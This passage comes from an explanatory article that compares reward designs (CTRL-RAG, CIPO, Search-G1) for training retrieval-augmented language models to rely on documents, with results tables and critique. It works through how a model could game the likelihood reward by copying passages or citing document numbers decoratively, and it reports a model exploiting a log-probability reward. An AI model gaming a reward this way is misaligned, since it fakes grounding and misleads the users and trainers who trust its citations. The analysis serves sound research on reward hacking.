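The researchers call their method a hybrid of internal and external signals. The log-likelihoods are internal because they come from the model being trained. The labels that identify the supporting documents are external, so the likelihood reward is a hybrid even on its own. Multiplying it by answer match adds a second external signal, the reference answer.

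### Results by model and test set

Tan and colleagues trained models of two sizes, with and without reasoning before the answer. The table shows the models' PRGB scores after training with different rewards. "Match and citations" is the usual external reward, which weights the two parts equally.

| Model | Answer match | Match and citations | Likelihood | Likelihood × match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
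| 8B, reasoning first | 86.7 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| 8B, answering directly | 76.6 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| 30B, reasoning first | 85.9 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| 30B, answering directly | 76.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

On PRGB, the likelihood reward's gains over answer match are 1.4, 0, 3.6 and 2.0 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that it beats the alternatives by more than three points in every comparison. The 8-billion-parameter model that answers directly gained only 2.5 points even over its own score before reinforcement learning.

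The product did better, beating both external rewards in all four settings. Its lead over match and citations was 1.0 to 2.8 points. Tan and colleagues report one score per setting with no error range, so the smaller differences may be noise, but they all favor the product.

On the other test sets, the likelihood reward compares with answer match as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | TriviaQA | PopQA | PubMedQA |
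|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning first | +0.1 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| 8B, answering directly | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +17.4 |
| 30B, reasoning first | +0.2 | +2.1 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +4.2 |
| 30B, answering directly | +1.0 | +2.8 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +6.4 |

The larger model improved on every set, including the four that supplied no training questions. The smaller model hardly changed except on PubMedQA. With reasoning, it got worse on two of the three multi-hop sets, although Tan and colleagues say the likelihood reward is better for multi-hop questions.

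The 17.4-point gain on PubMedQA accounts for nearly all of that model's higher average, but it may have little to do with faithfulness. Rewarding citation markers alone raised the same model's score from 43.0% to 63.2%. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning to give a usable yes, no or maybe.

Tan and colleagues also tracked how predictable the model's answers were during training. Predictability rose early and then levelled off when all documents were present, but it kept falling when the key document was removed. They conclude that the model was relying less on memory. This may be true, but the reward directly favours answers that are improbable without the document, so the trend would appear whether the model changed where it got its facts or only how it worded them.

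### Copied text and document numbers

The reward formula appears to allow two ways to raise the score without making the answer itself rely more on the documents. Tan and colleagues tested neither, so both are inferences from the formula.

A model could raise this reward by copying from a passage, because the passage's exact wording is much less probable once the passage is removed. Suppose the model adds a copied sentence of 28 tokens, each contributing 1, to the memory answer above, which has 36 tokens and a total contribution of 0.6. The reward becomes 28.6 / √64, or about 3.6, which is more than the document-based answer earned. The copied sentence depends on the document, but "Malfunkshun" still came from memory. Multiplying the reward by answer match would not help, because the answer is correct.

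A model could also cite document numbers. If removing a document also removes its number from the context, a phrase such as "see doc 2" becomes harder to predict. Four such tokens with a total contribution of 5 would raise the memory answer's reward from 0 to 5.6 / √40, or about 0.9. Tan and colleagues show token-level scores for only one example, where the high-scoring tokens include document numbers and a date taken from a document. They take this as a sign that the reward directs the model to its sources, but such scores are compatible with both honest and decorative citations.

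The PRGB results are only partial evidence against these shortcuts. The likelihood reward beat citation recall on PRGB by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so it evidently taught more than adding markers. But PRGB's scoring program searches for keywords, and an answer that copies more text is more likely to contain them. A better test would measure how much of the answer is copied before and after training, as studies of support rewards do, and recalculate the contribution using only the tokens that state the answer.

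### Facts that appear in more than one document

Removing one document is also a poor test when another contains the same fact. If the harbour records and an old newspaper both give 1887 as the year the lighthouse began operating, a model can get the date from either. Removing one leaves the answer almost as probable as before, so an answer taken entirely from the documents could receive no reward.

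Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this kind of test fails. They used questions about long reports, where a chart and a sentence may give the same figure. First they covered only the location that the dataset labels as evidence, then every copy they had found. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct:

| Model | Labelled location covered | All known copies covered |
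|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41–56% of the correct answers, the first test found no dependence and the second did. Each percentage comes from only 25 to 32 answers, and the researchers had chosen inputs that contained a copy. In a broader sample, about a fifth of the questions had a copy outside the labelled evidence, and for financial reports the share was about half.

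A tester can reduce the problem by removing all copies of a fact together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for the copies, which lowered the share of surviving answers to 32–38% for the three models other than GPT-6.1. Even removing every copy shows only that an answer depends on the fact. If two documents contain it, removing one or both can't show which one the model read.

Another remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages a document's effect over every possible order of adding the documents. If either of two documents is enough, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each averages 0.5. Removing one document at a time gives both 0. The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the documents, more than a billion for 30 documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids this by having a language model judge which sources support each point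 of the finished answer. This takes much less computation, but it divides credit according to how well the documents support the answer rather than how much they influenced the model.

### Labels, computation and wrong documents

CTRL-RAG requires a way to identify which documents to remove. HotpotQA and MuSiQue label these documents, but a company's own files usually don't have such labels. The reward also takes extra computation. An answer with four supporting documents has to be scored up to five times, although scoring a finished answer is faster than writing a new one.

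Tan and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the documents can be wrong. If the only document about the lighthouse is the leaflet with the misprint 1878, the likelihood reward is higher for "1878" than for a correct "1887" from memory. The product gives both answers a reward of zero, "1878" because it is wrong and "1887" because it doesn't depend on the leaflet. GRPO then doesn't reinforce the correct date over the misprint.

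Tan and colleagues left out the KL penalty, a common safeguard against drift, because every run that used it collapsed within 20 steps. They attribute the collapse to the penalty opposing the changes in probability that the reward encouraged.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, developed a related reward that needs no document labels. After each search, the method compares how probable the model's next thought and query are when it can attend to the new results and when it can't:

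reward per token = (log-likelihood with results visible − log-likelihood with results hidden) / tokens

This takes one extra scoring pass and made training steps 5–9% longer. But without labels, the model is also rewarded when useless text influences it. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.5 judged which evidence each rollout used.

| Training reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
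|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 18.6% | 12.4% | 33.6 |
| Evidence only | 43.8% | 31.7% | 39.3 |
| Both | 55.2% | 10.6% | 45.6 |

Rewarding dependence alone made the model use more of everything it found, and adding the answer reward corrected this. The judge saw only the rollouts, so its percentages measure apparent use of evidence, but combining the two rewards also gave better F1 scores.

The same problem arises when a reward is based on changed answers instead of changed probabilities. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes an early version that rewarded any change in the answer after the evidence changed. It gave equal credit for correcting a wrong answer and for spoiling a correct one, and the two effects cancelled out.

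### Why confidence does not show grounding

Both Malfunkshun answers had a log-likelihood of −12 with all documents in the context. A reward based on confidence would use only that number, so it would score them the same. Their log-likelihoods differ only when a document is missing. A less confident answer can even depend more on its document, for instance if its log-likelihood is −20 with the document and −50 without it.

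Training on confidence mostly strengthens what the model already tends to say. *No Free Lunch* (2025) explains that such rewards measure how far a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs. Suppose the harbour records now give 1892, but the model answers "1887" from memory 60% of the time and "1892" 40% of the time. Rewarding confidence would make "1887" more frequent, so the model's answers would match the document less often. If the percentages were reversed, the same reward would make them match more often.

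Training on confidence rewards can also fail. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which studied mathematical and other reasoning, a model quickly exploited a reward based on log-probability, and training became unstable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a general pattern of early success followed by collapse. CTRL-RAG is less vulnerable because a general rise in confidence raises both log-likelihoods and largely cancels out, though the copying example suggests that it can be exploited in other ways.

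The confidence a model states in words has a similar weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two extra passages, and asked how sure they were. Average confidence rose when the extra passages were irrelevant. When the extra passages contradicted the right answer, confidence stayed about the same, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by roughly a third. A reward for stated confidence could therefore increase just because the search returned more irrelevant text.

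### Predicting dependence from hidden states

Internal signals can be more useful if researchers first calibrate them by removing documents. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, do this with hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. They train two small classifiers, called readouts, on these states:

- **Memory readout.** It uses the state at the end of the prompt to estimate the probability b that the model could answer closed-book.
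- **Reliance readout.** It uses the state at the end of the answer to estimate the probability d that the answer would change if the retrieved text were deleted.

The training labels come from experiments on 300 separate questions. The model answers each question without searching, which gives the labels for b. It also answers each question with searches. A program then deletes the retrieved text but keeps the model's reasoning, and the model finishes the answer again. If the answer changes, the label for d is 1.

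A correct answer then earns one of two rewards:

after searching: 1 + 0.6 × d × (1 − b), minus 0.02 for more than one search

without searching: 1 + 0.5 × b

A wrong answer earns 0.05, and one in an invalid format −0.1. The table applies the formulas to correct answers to the Billy Giles question, with at most one search:

| Correct answer | Model probably doesn't know it (b = 0.1) | Model probably knows it (b = 0.9) |
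|---|---|---|
| Searched and relied on the results (d = 0.9) | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Searched but recalled the answer (d = 0.1) | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Answered directly | 1.05 | 1.45 |

Search-G1 therefore has a different aim from CTRL-RAG, whose combined reward is zero for an answer the model recalls from memory. Search-G1 encourages a model to use documents when it needs them and to skip the search when it doesn't. This suits a general assistant better than a system whose users want to check every answer against a contract.

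The readouts predicted their labels well at first. A common measure of this is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the reliance readout reached an AUC of 0.96 on Natural Questions and 0.87 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The number of searches and the length of the response were little better than guessing.

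Training changes the model's hidden states, so old readouts stop working. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeat the experiments and refit both readouts about every 25 updates. The table compares readouts after 150 updates on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Readout and model size | Never refitted | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, 3B | 0.589 | 0.878 |
| Reliance, 7B | 0.608 | 0.891 |
| Memory, 3B | 0.482 | 0.786 |
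| Memory, 7B | 0.501 | 0.804 |

Without refitting, the memory readout was no better than guessing. Accuracy was only slightly lower, with exact match for the smaller model at 35.7% instead of 36.8%. Someone tracking only accuracy could easily have missed that half of the reward signal had failed. Because correctness dominates the reward, the model can keep learning to answer even when the information about reliance is mostly noise.

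Refitting takes fairly little computation. Once the model has answered the 300 questions with searches, the experiments need at most 1,800 more answers per cycle, compared with the 16,000 it produces for training. Deleting the documents for every training answer instead could require up to 16,000 more.

To test how much answers depend on the documents without relying on the readouts, the researchers replaced the answer in the retrieved documents with a different one. On Natural Questions, the trained 3-billion-parameter model kept its original answer in 3.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for their adapted version of Search-R1 and 6.9% for the untrained model with search. All three rates are low, so this test left little room for improvement.

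Human annotators found a larger difference when they judged whether the retrieved evidence fully supported 180 correct answers from each method. The evidence fully supported 73.3% of Search-G1's answers, 67.8% of those from a model trained with GPT-5 as the judge, and 47.2% of Search-R1's, but the three samples contained different questions. On 600 shared questions, a score that combined correctness and support was 0.360 for Search-G1, 0.355 for the model trained with the GPT-5 judge, and 0.275 for Search-R1. Search-G1 performed about as well as the model trained with the much more expensive GPT-5 reward, but there is no evidence that it did better.

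The deletion experiment can miss an answer's dependence on its documents because it keeps the model's reasoning. If the model has already written "the currency is the pound sterling", it can repeat that after the passages are gone, and the label will wrongly indicate that it didn't need them. To check this, Cheng and colleagues also deleted intermediate reasoning. The labels agreed in about 95% of cases, so the error seems uncommon for short answers. It could matter more for long reports, where a model may take many notes before it writes the final text, but Search-G1 has not been tested on those.
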